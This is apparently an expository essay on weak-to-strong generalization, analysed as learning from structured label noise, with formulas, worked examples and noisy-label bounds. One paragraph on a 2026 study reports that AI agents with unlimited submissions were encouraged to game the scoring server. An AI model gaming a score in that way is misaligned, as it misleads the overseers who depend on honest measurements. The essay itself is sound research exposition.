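# Weak-to-strong generalization as learning from structured label noise

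## Weak supervisors, strong students and label noise

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable pretrained model is trained only on a less capable model's labels and becomes more accurate than that model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) named the effect and introduced the standard experiment for studying it. The work was motivated by a limit of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the main way developers steer language models. In this method, people rate a model's outputs and further training favours the highly rated ones. It works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones, but few people could read a million lines of intricate code and reliably say whether it is safe to run. Nobody in 2023 had a superhuman model to experiment on, so the OpenAI team used a small model in place of the human rater and a large model in place of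 the superhuman one.

Machine-learning researchers have long trained models on labels that are partly wrong, because a crowd worker was careless or because someone collected the labels automatically from the text around an image. These errors are called label noise. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that between 8.0% and 38.5% of the labels in real-world datasets are corrupt. A weak model's labels are also partly wrong, so results about label noise should apply to them, to an extent that depends on the kind of mistakes the model makes.

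### The three-step experiment

Most tasks in this line of work are classification problems. Each input, say a science question with a proposed answer, has a true label, here "correct" or "incorrect". A pretrained language model has already learned from a very large body of text by predicting what comes next, and fine-tuning continues its training on examples of one task. The experiment fine-tunes three times:

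1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels. This is the weak supervisor, or teacher. It then predicts labels for examples outside its own training set, and these predictions, right or wrong, are the weak labels (or pseudolabels).
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the weak labels alone. This is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune the same large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, the level the student could be expected to reach with good supervision.

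For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, keeping questions about the same passage together. They trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other, because its predictions on its own training examples would overstate its accuracy. They decided when to stop training the student by checking its agreement with weak labels on held-out examples, without using true labels. During development, however, they compared their methods against true labels many times, so they set aside the full GPT-4 model and about half of the language tasks.

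The usual yardstick is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it out as

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}},$$

where each term is an accuracy on test examples with true labels. Suppose the supervisor gets 70% of the test right, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has gained 10 points out of a possible 20, and PGR is 0.5. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0 and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. Negative values are possible, and so are values above 1.

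PGR is easy to misread because it is a ratio. If the weak supervisor, student and ceiling have accuracies of 70%, 71% and 72%, PGR is 0.5, but an error of one percentage point in the student's measured accuracy would move it to 0 or 1. PGR can also rank students in the opposite order from accuracy. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label ImageNet photographs, and trained linear probes on the labels. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the internal activations of a frozen pretrained network. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate. A probe on the smaller of two pretrained networks reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and a probe on the larger one reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. The larger network produced the better classifier but the lower PGR, 41.5% against 57.8%, because its ceiling was further above AlexNet's accuracy.

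### Results from 2023 and since

The main experiments used pretrained models of the same general design as GPT-4, spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. They covered three kinds of task. The language tasks were 22 public datasets, recast as yes-or-no questions with the two answers about equally common, so that guessing scores 50%. The chess task was to find the best first move in a puzzle. The reward modelling task was to predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred, the judgement that reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on.

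Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting. On the language tasks, PGR stayed above 20% even when the supervisor was much smaller than the student. It rose with the size of either model and was often above 50% for the largest students. In chess, PGR passed 40% where supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors, and for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew. Some chess students did worse than the same pretrained model without fine-tuning, so a student can outscore its supervisor even though training on the weak labels made it worse. On reward modelling, the task closest to the original concern, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

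With plain fine-tuning on weak labels, the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks was about 25% for the widest gap between supervisor and student. Adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers raised it to nearly 80%. Where the gap was small, the same term had little effect or did some harm.

The 2023 results come from one company's unreleased models and, for reward modelling, from proprietary data, so outsiders could not repeat the experiments exactly. Scherlis and colleagues reproduced the language setup with openly available models in 2024. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) builds on their version, using four weak models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, three strong models of 7 to 9 billion, and 15 of the original tasks.

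Simple methods have not improved much on harder tests. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to supervise a four-billion-parameter one on chat preferences, mathematics and code, and most of its baselines reached a PGR of only about 0.2. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the chat data and reached 0.23. A team of AI agents then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97. The agents could submit unlimited predictions to the scoring server, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this encouraged them to game the score. One of the agents' better ideas, when applied to Claude Sonnet 4 at production scale, gave an improvement too small to tell from noise. The 0.97 result is therefore evidence that the gap can close on one dataset, but it is weaker evidence that anyone has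 a general method for closing it.

### How a model learns from labels

Training a classifier amounts to choosing a function from a set of candidates. That set is the hypothesis class. For a linear probe it contains only the linear functions of the frozen activations, and for a fine-tuned language model it is vastly larger. The standard rule for choosing is empirical risk minimization: take the candidate with the lowest average loss on the training examples,

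$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), \tilde y_i\big),$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the hypothesis class, $\tilde y_i$ is the label supplied for input $x_i$, and the loss $\ell$ measures how far the prediction is from that label. Nothing in the formula distinguishes a true label from a false one. Applying it to noisy labels as though they were correct is noise-ignorant training, a practice that *Label Noise* (2024) analyses under the name "noise ignorant empirical risk minimization". The plain fine-tuning of a strong student is the same practice with a weak model as the source of the labels.

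A hard label names one class, while a soft label gives a probability for each class. A supervisor that assigns "correct" a probability of 51% and one that assigns it 99% produce the same hard label but very different soft labels. Burns and colleagues trained their students on soft labels for the language and reward tasks, and on hard labels for chess, where the label was the weak model's preferred move. The basic definitions in the noise literature assume hard labels, so the distinction matters when comparing these experiments with that work.

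### Three kinds of label noise

Write $y$ for the true label of an input $x$ and $\tilde y$ for the label that the learner sees. With two classes, the flip probability

$$\rho(x, y) = P(\tilde y \neq y \mid x, y)$$

describes the noise completely, one example at a time. Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, picture each label as the result of a coin toss, in which the coin's bias is the flip probability at that example. The kinds of noise differ in what the bias may depend on.

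Symmetric noise flips every label with the same probability, like a medical rapid test that is wrong equally often for everyone who takes it. With $K$ classes and noise rate $\delta$, a label stays correct with probability $1-\delta$ and becomes each wrong class with probability $\delta/(K-1)$.

In class-conditional noise, the probability that a label is flipped depends only on the true class. For example, annotators might mistake dogs for cats more often than cats for dogs, with the same error rate for every photo of a given animal. A table of probabilities with one row per true class and one column per observed label fully specifies the noise.

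Under instance-dependent noise, the probability that a label is flipped can vary with the input. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a dog that loses contrast until the fur and snout disappear and the remaining silhouette looks like a black cat. Islam and colleagues regard the instance-dependent model as the realistic one because degraded and ambiguous inputs are mislabeled more often than clear ones.

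Each kind contains the one before it as a special case. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) uses "instance-dependent" only for flips that depend on the input alone, and has a separate name for flips that depend on both the input and the true class. The term now commonly covers both. The same paper defines a narrower model in which labels flip more often for inputs closer to the boundary between two classes, which is a reasonable first guess at how a mediocre classifier makes mistakes.

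A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs, 500 of dogs and 500 of cats, and a quarter of each are dim. Three labellers are each right 80% of the time. The first makes errors at random. The second mislabels 36% of the dogs and 4% of the cats, at random within each group. The third labels every bright photograph correctly but mislabels 80% of the 250 dim ones. A student who can distinguish both the animals and the lighting sorts the photographs into four groups and gives every photograph the most common label in its group. After learning from either of the first two labellers, the student gets every photograph right, because most labels in each group are correct. After learning from the third, it gets every dim photograph wrong and is 75% accurate, below the labeller's 80%.

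Burns and colleagues placed their supervisors' errors in the instance-dependent category and expected them to be much harder to overcome than uniform noise.

### Why the student does not simply copy

A strong student should be able to reproduce its supervisor's mistakes. Song and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that deep networks can fit an entire training set whatever share of its labels is corrupt, and then do poorly on new examples. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, a student that fits the weak labels perfectly agrees with its supervisor on every input, so its PGR is zero. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites some evidence of this from language-model experiments, in which adding more and more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminates the student's gain, even with a large gap in capacity between the two models.

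Yet students do gain, and sometimes the gain looks impossible from the accuracies alone. *Great Models Think Alike* gives the example of a student that starts at 60%, is trained by a supervisor at 70%, and finishes at 75%. Suppose a supervisor gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and its student gets 80 right. The student may have kept all 70 right answers and corrected 10 mistakes, or it may have corrected 18 mistakes and gotten 8 questions wrong that the supervisor had right. PGR is the same in both cases, but the first student agrees with its supervisor on 90 questions and the second on 74.

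Agreement therefore gives information that accuracy doesn't. A student with perfect knowledge of the truth would agree with this supervisor on exactly 70 questions, so any agreement above 70 means the student shares some of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that agreement after plain fine-tuning was consistently high, and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, on all three kinds of task. Their students were copying mistakes, but fewer than they could have, and the larger students copied fewer than the smaller ones despite having more capacity to memorize.

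The accuracy of weak labels alone does not determine how much a student copies them. Burns and colleagues constructed sets of weak labels with the same error rate but with the errors on different examples, and the students' results varied widely.

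## Whether a weak model's mistakes count as label noise

Burns and colleagues classed their supervisors' mistakes as instance-dependent noise. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, doubt that the description fits, because a trained model does not label inputs at random. The distinction matters because a student that sees enough examples can average out random mistakes, but if the mistakes follow from the input, more examples may only teach the student those mistakes more thoroughly.

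### The argument from fixed functions

Lang and colleagues assume that every input $x$ has exactly one true label, $y(x)$. Theorists of label noise often make the same assumption. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) treats the truth as a fixed function and attributes errors to the source of the labels. The assumption suits science questions better than reward modelling, where two people can prefer different replies without either being mistaken.

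The second premise is that the supervisor is also a function of the input, $\tilde y(x)$. Lang and colleagues illustrate this with two keyword rules for sorting documents by sentiment. A document containing "incredible" gets a positive label, one containing "horrible" gets a negative label, and any other document gets no label. A neural network's weights are fixed after training, so its most probable label for a given input doesn't change either.

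With both premises in place, the flip probability at each input has only two possible values:

$$\rho(x) = \mathbf{1}[\tilde y(x) \neq y(x)] \in \{0, 1\}.$$

If the supervisor labels the same input repeatedly, it gives the same label every time, so the labels are all right or all wrong. No separate process corrupts them.

Class-conditional noise cannot describe such a supervisor. With a single flip probability of 0 or 1 for a whole class, the supervisor would get every member right or every member wrong. The same argument rules out Tsybakov noise, a standard model in which labels become nearly random near the boundary between classes but the true label is always at least as likely as the false one. Lang and colleagues are more cautious about instance-dependent noise, which they call "arguably not appropriate" here. Their own analysis divides the labelled inputs in each class into correctly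 and incorrectly labelled sets and assumes that the incorrect share is below one half. It uses no flip probabilities, and their theorems concern how the two sets lie relative to each other.

### Flip probabilities of 0 and 1

By definition, a weak model's fixed mistakes can count as label noise, with a flip probability of 1 on the examples it gets wrong and 0 on the rest. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* allows flip probabilities from 0 to 1 inclusive, so its noise model includes a deterministic supervisor as an extreme case.

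The trouble comes with the paper's next assumption. Let $\rho_1(x)$ and $\rho_{-1}(x)$ be the probabilities that the label of $x$ flips when the true label is 1 and when it is −1. The analysis requires

$$\rho_1(x) + \rho_{-1}(x) < 1$$

at every input, which guarantees that the observed label always carries some information about the true one. Where the supervisor is wrong, one of the two probabilities equals 1, and the sum cannot be below 1 whatever the other one is. Every single mistake therefore breaks the assumption. Deterministic mistakes can have the name of instance-dependent noise, but they don't get the theorems that depend on this condition.

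*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) has a more typical example of noise that depends on the input. Its experiments give each example a difficulty score and flip the labels of harder examples more often, at average rates of up to 30%. Because labels flip independently and every flip probability stays below 0.45, a majority vote among enough annotators who erred this way would give the correct label on even the hardest example. Copies of one weak model would all give the same label, so a majority vote among them would repeat the model's mistakes.

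### Sampled labels, soft labels and the supervisor's training data

Researchers used neural networks to generate label noise before anyone wrote about weak-to-strong generalization. In *Strength from Weakness*, Robinson, Jegelka and Sra (2020) trained an auxiliary network to 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and used its predictions as weak labels to imitate an annotator whose errors depend on the example. For comparison, they made a second set of labels by keeping each true label with 90% probability and otherwise drawing a class at random from all ten, which makes about 9% of the labels wrong.

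One experiment compared weak labels from a network with randomly corrupted labels. The learner first learned features from the weak labels and then learned the task from a smaller set of $n$ true labels. Its error fell roughly in proportion to $n^{-\gamma}$, so a larger $\gamma$ means that error falls faster as true labels are added. Without weak labels, $\gamma$ was about 0.45. When the number of weak labels grew with the square of $n$, $\gamma$ rose to 0.97 with the network's labels and 0.81 with the randomly corrupted ones. By this measure, the network's mistakes were no worse than random ones. However, the true labels gave the learner a chance to correct systematic mistakes, which a strong student trained only on weak labels doesn't have.

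In *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, Dawson and Polikar (2021) model several networks that label separate parts of a dataset, each drawing its labels at random from its predicted class probabilities. They write that a network's own classification error "assumes the role of instance-dependent label noise". In their experiments, though, the honest labellers always gave the most probable class, so their labelling was not random. Ten such networks, each trained on 200 handwritten digits, were wrong about 7.6% of the time.

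Suppose a supervisor sampled its labels instead of always choosing the most probable one. If it gives the true label a probability of 30% at some input, a sampled label there is wrong 70% of the time, whereas the most probable label would be wrong every time. The flip probability is then strictly between 0 and 1, which fits noise theory better. But it is still above one half, so a student that averages many such labels learns the wrong answer.

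Soft labels look like a halfway case, but they are as deterministic as hard ones, because the probability $q(x)$ that the supervisor gives to "correct" is itself a fixed function of the input. They are connected to sampling through the usual training loss, cross-entropy. If the student gives "correct" a probability $f(x)$, then

$$-q\log f - (1-q)\log(1-f) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y \sim q}\big[\ell(f,\tilde y)\big].$$

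The left side is the student's loss on the soft label, and the right side is its average loss over hard labels drawn from $q$. Training on a soft label therefore amounts to training on every possible hard label, weighted by its probability, with no random sampling. Burns and colleagues used the weak model's preferred moves as chess labels, which also involved no random sampling.

The supervisor's training data are a more promising source of randomness. Burns and colleagues drew the 50,000 puzzles for their chess supervisors at random, and a different draw would have produced a supervisor with somewhat different mistakes. Over all possible draws, each input has a flip probability anywhere from 0 to 1. But the student learns from one supervisor, and a single draw determines all of that supervisor's labels, so averaging over many of them won't remove its mistakes. Errors cancel when each label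 is flipped independently. Dawson and Polikar's arrangement comes closer to that, since mistakes peculiar to one network affect only its part of the data, but averaging would not remove a mistake that all the networks make.

### Noise relative to the student

Every label in a finished dataset is fixed, including labels that crowd workers got wrong through carelessness. A student that sees one label per input cannot tell whether that label was produced at random or by a rule. If the mistakes follow a rule, features of a new input can help the student predict whether its label will be wrong, provided the student can detect those features. Random mistakes cannot be predicted from the input.

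This suggests defining the flip rate from the student's side. Let $\varphi(x)$ stand for whatever the student can distinguish about an input. The flip rate that matters for this student is

$$\rho_\varphi(z) = P\big(\tilde y(x) \neq y(x) \mid \varphi(x) = z\big),$$

the share of mistakes among all the inputs that look alike to it. Each input still contributes a 0 or a 1, but their average can be anything in between.

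Whether the keyword rules' mistakes act as label noise depends on the student. Lang and colleagues consider one student whose only input is which words a document contains. It can reproduce the rules exactly, including their mistakes, by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and no weight on any other word. Their other student, a linear probe on SentenceBERT, a network that turns a text into a vector representing its meaning, is more accurate than the rules on the documents they label. A negative review that happens to contain "incredible" is close in meaning to other negative reviews, most of which have the right label, so its wrong label acts like random label noise for this student.

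Lang and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the student's importance, so the two positions are compatible. They are right that the supervisor's mistakes are deterministic given the whole input, but the mistakes can still be random given only the part of the input that a student uses.

The relative definition has a weakness with large language models, which discard little of their input. If $\varphi$ kept everything, the flip rates would return to 0 and 1. They stay in between because a student with only a few thousand examples cannot learn a separate answer for every possible input and has to treat many inputs alike. Nobody can tell from a fine-tuned network which inputs it treats alike, so $\rho_\varphi$ is easier to use for explaining a result than for predicting one.

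### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 inputs fall into two groups, one of 250 and one of 750, and all inputs in a group have the same true label. The supervisor is a fixed function that makes 200 mistakes on these inputs. The student can tell the groups apart but cannot distinguish inputs within a group, so it learns the most common weak label in each, as in the earlier example of dog and cat photographs.

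If the mistakes fall evenly, the student corrects all 200. If instead 160 of them fall in the small group and 40 in the large one, the student corrects the 40 but gets the entire small group wrong, because 64% of the labels there are wrong. Its error is then 25%, compared with the supervisor's 20%. It copied 160 of its 250 mistakes from the supervisor and made the other 90 on inputs the supervisor had labelled correctly.

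Changing the student, with the labels left as they are, changes the result again:

| Where the 200 mistakes fall | What the student can tell apart | Mistakes copied | Mistakes added | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 250 and 150 of 750 | The two groups | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 160 of 250 and 40 of 750 | The two groups | 160 | 90 | 25% |
| 160 of 250 and 40 of 750 | The two groups, and the 160 mislabelled inputs within the small one | 160 | 0 | 16% |
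| 160 of 250 and 40 of 750 | Every input | 200 | 0 | 20% |

Sharpening the student's distinctions improves its accuracy at first, because it stops getting the 90 correctly labelled inputs wrong. With the sharpest distinctions, it copies the supervisor exactly and no longer corrects the 40 mislabelled inputs.

For any such grouping, let group $g$ contain a share $p_g$ of the inputs and have flip rate $\rho_g$. With two classes, and leaving aside ties, the student beats its supervisor when

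$$\sum_{g:\,\rho_g < 1/2} p_g\,\rho_g \;>\; \sum_{g:\,\rho_g > 1/2} p_g\,(1-\rho_g).$$

The left side counts the mistakes that the student corrects, and the right side counts the correct labels that it overturns. In the second row of the table, these are 4% and 9%. The example is a simplification, because a real network doesn't take a clean majority vote within sharply separated groups. Noisy-label theory has a graded version of the same test, which uses a quantity called relative signal strength.

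### Imitability

The supervisors in the first two rows of the table differ in the imitability of their errors, which is how easily a given student can learn to predict those errors from the input. Knowing an input's group helps the student a great deal in predicting whether the label is wrong if the mistakes cluster in certain groups, but doesn't help at all if they are spread evenly across groups.

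How imitable errors are depends on the errors, the student, and how much data the student gets. Burns and colleagues likewise hold that a weak model's errors must be considered in relation to the particular strong model. They conjecture that, of two strong models equally good at the task, the one better at imitating the weak labels will generalize worse after plain fine-tuning. They also expect future models to be very good at predicting what people think and say, because so much of their training text comes from people. Those models could then imitate human mistakes more easily than today's students imitate a small model's mistakes, in which case current results would be too optimistic.

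Error rate is a separate matter, since both supervisors in the example are wrong 20% of the time. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a similar example for predicting numbers instead of classes. The supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the largest part of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can represent. The supervisors' mistakes need not be random in this setup, which includes random noise only in the small set of clean labels used for checking.

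A guarantee that depends on the error rate but not on the student is weak. Lang and colleagues apply an earlier bound from the weak-supervision literature to their keyword example. If the rules are wrong on a share $\alpha$ of the documents they label, the bound limits the student's error on those documents to $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 0.2$ that is 64%, so the bound can't show that the student improves on the rules.

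A student model can't always imitate errors that depend on the input. If a supervisor mislabels every document whose character count is divisible by five, the input determines every mistake, but a language model fine-tuned on a few thousand documents would probably be unable to distinguish the mistakes from 20% random noise. A student can also learn errors that depend only on the class. If a supervisor labels a random 60% of dogs as cats, its student will learn to call every dog a cat.

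Task difficulty is the easiest of the three to confuse with imitability, because weak models tend to fail on hard examples. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) suggests that random human slips are probably easy to fix and that errors on examples people find hard seem harder. This is plausible, but it depends on how the labeller fails. If the labeller guesses on hard examples, the errors have no pattern to learn. In the noise process of *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, the true label stays the more probable one at every level of difficulty, so a student that could recognize the hard examples would still correct their labels, given enough data. A student can learn the errors, however, when the labeller applies a misleading shortcut to hard examples. Easy examples can also carry imitable errors, for instance if a supervisor mislabels every long question, however simple.

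The two properties also require different measurements. Burns and colleagues rated an example's difficulty by the smallest model that predicts its true label, provided that every larger model they tried does too. This rating requires true labels and a range of model sizes, but it does not depend on which supervisor labelled the data. Measuring imitability requires a particular supervisor's labels and a particular student.

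## What noisy-label theory predicts for weak supervision

Theorists of label noise describe a two-class task by two probabilities at each input $x$: $\eta(x)$, the probability that the true label is 1 rather than −1, and $\tilde\eta(x)$, the probability that the observed label is 1. The Bayes classifier assigns every input its more probable true label, which gives it the lowest possible error rate. With a flexible enough model and enough data, training that ignores the noise produces a classifier that assigns every input its more probable observed label instead. If these two labels agree at every input, the trained model matches the Bayes classifier, however many individual labels are wrong. Where they differ, more data only make the model more confident in the wrong label.

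The usual measure of harm is excess error, a classifier's error rate on true labels minus the Bayes classifier's. If each input has exactly one true label, as Lang and colleagues assume, the Bayes classifier is never wrong, so excess error equals the error rate.

### Symmetric noise

Under symmetric noise with $K$ classes and noise rate $\delta$, a classifier's error against the noisy labels, $\tilde R(f)$, follows directly from its error against the true ones, $R(f)$. Where the classifier is right, it disagrees with the observed label with probability $\delta$. Where it is wrong, it disagrees with probability $1-\delta/(K-1)$, because a flipped label sometimes lands on the same wrong class. Weighting the two cases gives

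$$\tilde R(f) = \delta + \Big(1 - \frac{K\delta}{K-1}\Big) R(f).$$

As long as $\delta$ is below $(K-1)/K$, the factor in brackets is positive, so the candidate with the lowest noisy error also has the lowest true error. This holds for any hypothesis class. The limit is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten, and *Label Noise* shows accuracy collapsing at those points in simulations. With ten classes and 89% noise, the true class gets 11% of the labels, which is more than the just under 10% that each wrong class gets.

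Label noise increases the amount of data needed to tell classifiers apart. With two classes, 20% noise multiplies differences in error by 0.6, so classifiers with true errors of 5% and 10% have noisy errors of 23% and 26%, a gap of 3 points instead of 5. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so telling the two apart takes roughly $1/0.6^2 \approx 2.8$ times as many examples as with clean labels.

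The formula describes error rates, but training usually minimizes a smoother loss such as cross-entropy. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* cites a result by Long and Servedio that minimizing a convex loss over linear classifiers under symmetric noise can produce a classifier close to random guessing. The problem goes away if the hypothesis class is rich enough.

### Flip rates that vary with the input

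Suppose now that the flip probability depends on the input but is the same for both true labels, $\rho_1(x)=\rho_{-1}(x)=\rho(x)$, and stays below one half. Then

$$\tilde\eta(x) - \tfrac12 = \big(1-2\rho(x)\big)\big(\eta(x)-\tfrac12\big).$$

The noise moves every probability towards one half but never past it, so the Bayes classifier stays the same. The same 2016 paper also shows that a classifier's excess error on true labels is at most $1/(1-2\rho_{\max})$ times its excess error on noisy labels, where $\rho_{\max}$ is the highest flip rate for any input. That multiplier is 5 when $\rho_{\max}$ is 0.4 and 10 when it is 0.45.

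This result assumes that the learner can choose any function. A learner with a restricted class may have to give up accuracy on some inputs to do well on others. Noisy training gives less weight to inputs whose labels flip often, so the learner might give up accuracy on the wrong inputs. If the class contains a classifier that is right on every input, there is no such trade-off and the result still holds.

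Equal flip rates matter more than they may seem to. The general analysis in the paper requires only that $\rho_1(x)+\rho_{-1}(x)<1$, and this weaker condition doesn't keep the Bayes classifier in place. The correct threshold for the observed probability moves from one half to

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big(\rho_{-1}(x)-\rho_1(x)\big).$$

If an input's true label is certainly 1 and the flip rates are $\rho_1 = 0.6$ and $\rho_{-1} = 0.1$, the observed label is 1 only 40% of the time. Training that ignores the noise uses a 50% threshold and wrongly predicts $-1$. A learner that knew the flip rates would use the correct threshold, 25%, and predict 1.

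If the flip rates sum to 1, even knowing them doesn't help. The observed probability is then $\tilde\eta(x)=\rho_{-1}(x)$ whatever the truth is, and the formula for recovering $\eta(x)$ divides by zero. Every mistake by a fixed supervisor also breaks the condition. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026) still rely on the condition in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*. They explain that the noisy label must be informative about the truth at each input, and that agreeing with it on average is not enough.

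Zhu and colleagues' method also needs some examples with both noisy and true labels, which a strong student doesn't have. It was built for data such as chest X-rays, where software extracts a large set of labels from health records and experts check a small subset. The method uses the checked subset to estimate the flip rates and shift the threshold accordingly.

### Relative signal strength

*Label Noise* drops the assumption that the clean and noisy Bayes classifiers agree everywhere, and asks how much of the input distribution they agree on and how strongly. It does this with relative signal strength, defined at each input as

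$$\mathcal{M}(x) = \min_{j}\; \frac{\max_i \tilde\eta_i(x) - \tilde\eta_j(x)}{\max_i \eta_i(x) - \eta_j(x)},$$

where $\eta_j(x)$ and $\tilde\eta_j(x)$ are the probabilities that the true and observed labels are class $j$, and $0/0$ counts as infinity. The numerator is how far class $j$ trails the leading class in the observed labels, and the denominator is how far it trails in the true ones.

For example, suppose an input certainly belongs to the second of three classes and its observed labels have probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The first class trails the second by 0.3 in the observed labels and by 1 in the true ones, a ratio of 0.3. The ratio for the third class is 0.5, so the signal strength is the smaller value, 0.3. If the observed label were always the third class, the signal strength would be 0, because the third class would not trail any other class in the observed labels. Ignoring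 ties, the signal strength is positive exactly where the clean and noisy Bayes classifiers agree.

With two classes the definition becomes

$$\mathcal{M}(x) = \max\left\{\frac{\tilde\eta(x)-\frac12}{\eta(x)-\frac12},\; 0\right\},$$

and if the truth is also fixed, it reduces to $\max\{1-2\rho(x), 0\}$. An input whose label flips 20% of the time has a signal of 0.6, one at 45% has 0.1, and one at 50% or above has none.

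The signal can exceed 1 when the truth is uncertain. If 70% of people prefer one of two chatbot replies and a reward model always picks that reply, its labels are more consistent than people's preferences, and the signal is $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$.

### An upper and a lower bound

Choose a signal level $\kappa$ and suppose that inputs with a signal above $\kappa$ make up at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the distribution. For noise-ignorant training on $n$ examples, *Label Noise* proves that

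$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\hat f) - R(f^*)\big] \;\le\; \varepsilon + \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}\right).$$

Here $\hat f$ is the trained classifier, $f^*$ is the Bayes classifier, and $V$ is the Natarajan dimension, which measures how many different labellings the hypothesis class can produce. The $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem requires the hypothesis class to contain the noisy Bayes classifier.

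The proof assumes the classifier is wrong on every weak-signal input, which adds at most $\varepsilon$ to its true excess error. At an input with a signal above $\kappa$, choosing the wrong class adds at most $1/\kappa$ times as much error against the true labels as against the noisy ones. Training drives the noisy excess error towards zero at the usual rate, so the true excess error on those inputs also goes to zero. Keeping the bound on that error constant as $\kappa$ shrinks takes $1/\kappa^2$ times as many examples as at $\kappa = 1$, or 100 times as many at $\kappa = 0.1$.

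The lower bound covers every possible learning rule, including those that try to clean or reweight the labels:

$$\inf_{\hat f}\,\sup\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(\hat f) - R(f^*)\big] \;\ge\; \frac{K-1}{K}\,\varepsilon + \Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac1n}\right).$$

The supremum is over all problems with the given $\varepsilon$ and $\kappa$, so the bound describes the worst problem for whichever rule the learner picks. The bound's first term comes from a single input that carries a share $\varepsilon$ of the distribution. The observed label there is always class 1, while the true label could be any of the $K$ classes. The training data look identical in every case, so no rule can do better than guessing, which is wrong with probability $(K-1)/K$.

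Because the two bounds nearly match, the paper argues that ignoring the noise is close to the best one can do without further assumptions. The bounds still differ in the first term because the learner in the lower bound knows which inputs are untrustworthy and can guess on them, whereas noise-ignorant training follows the labels.

The noise rate can be high even when $\varepsilon$ is small. CIFAR-10N is a version of CIFAR-10 that people labelled by hand, and 40.21% of the labels in its worst set are wrong. The paper that proves the theorem trains two linear classifiers on features from DINOv2, a pretrained image model, one with clean labels and one with noisy ones. It uses their outputs to estimate the signal at each image, and conjectures that at most 4% of the distribution has no signal. The classifier trained on the noisy labels reaches 95.71% accuracy, which is consistent with that figure.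 So human mistakes on these images mostly behave like random flips, at least for classifiers that use DINOv2's features.

### The same bounds for a fixed supervisor

Now let the truth be a fixed function $y(x)$ and the supervisor a fixed function $\tilde y(x)$ that is wrong on a share $\alpha$ of inputs. All the probabilities are then 0 or 1. Where the supervisor is right, every other class trails by 1 in both the observed and the true labels, so the signal is 1. Where it is wrong, the class it names doesn't trail in the observed labels but trails by 1 in the true ones, so the signal is 0. For any $\kappa$ below 1, the strong-signal inputs are exactly those the supervisor labels correctly. Therefore

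$$\varepsilon = \alpha.$$

The upper bound on the student's error is the supervisor's own error rate plus a term that shrinks with more data. If the supervisor is wrong 20% of the time, the bound never falls below 20%, so it does not guarantee any improvement on the supervisor.

The inequality behind the theorem shows why. With $\kappa$ taken up to 1, it says that for any classifier $f$

$$R(f) \;\le\; \alpha + P\big(f(x)\neq\tilde y(x)\big).$$

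The inequality holds because whenever the student is wrong, either the supervisor is also wrong or the student disagrees with it. The last term, the misfit, is the remaining disagreement between student and supervisor, and the inequality counts all of it as new error. But a student can improve on its supervisor only by disagreeing with it. If the student's error rate is 10 points lower, the two must differ on at least 10% of inputs.

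In the earlier example, a student trained by a 70% accurate supervisor reaches 80% accuracy. If the student agrees with the supervisor on 90 questions out of 100, the inequality gives an upper bound of 40% on the student's error. If it agrees on 74, the bound is 56%. The actual error is 20% in both cases. The bound gets looser as the student disagrees more, even though the student can only improve on the supervisor by disagreeing with some of its answers.

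For two classes, the lower bound is $\alpha/2$, or 10% for this supervisor, which is wrong 20% of the time. This means that no training rule can guarantee an error below 10% on every task where a supervisor is wrong that often. It doesn't rule out a student getting below 10% on a particular task. The argument applies directly to weak supervision because the untrustworthy input in the proof has a fixed wrong label. In the simplest version of the proof, the observed label is a deterministic function of the input everywhere.

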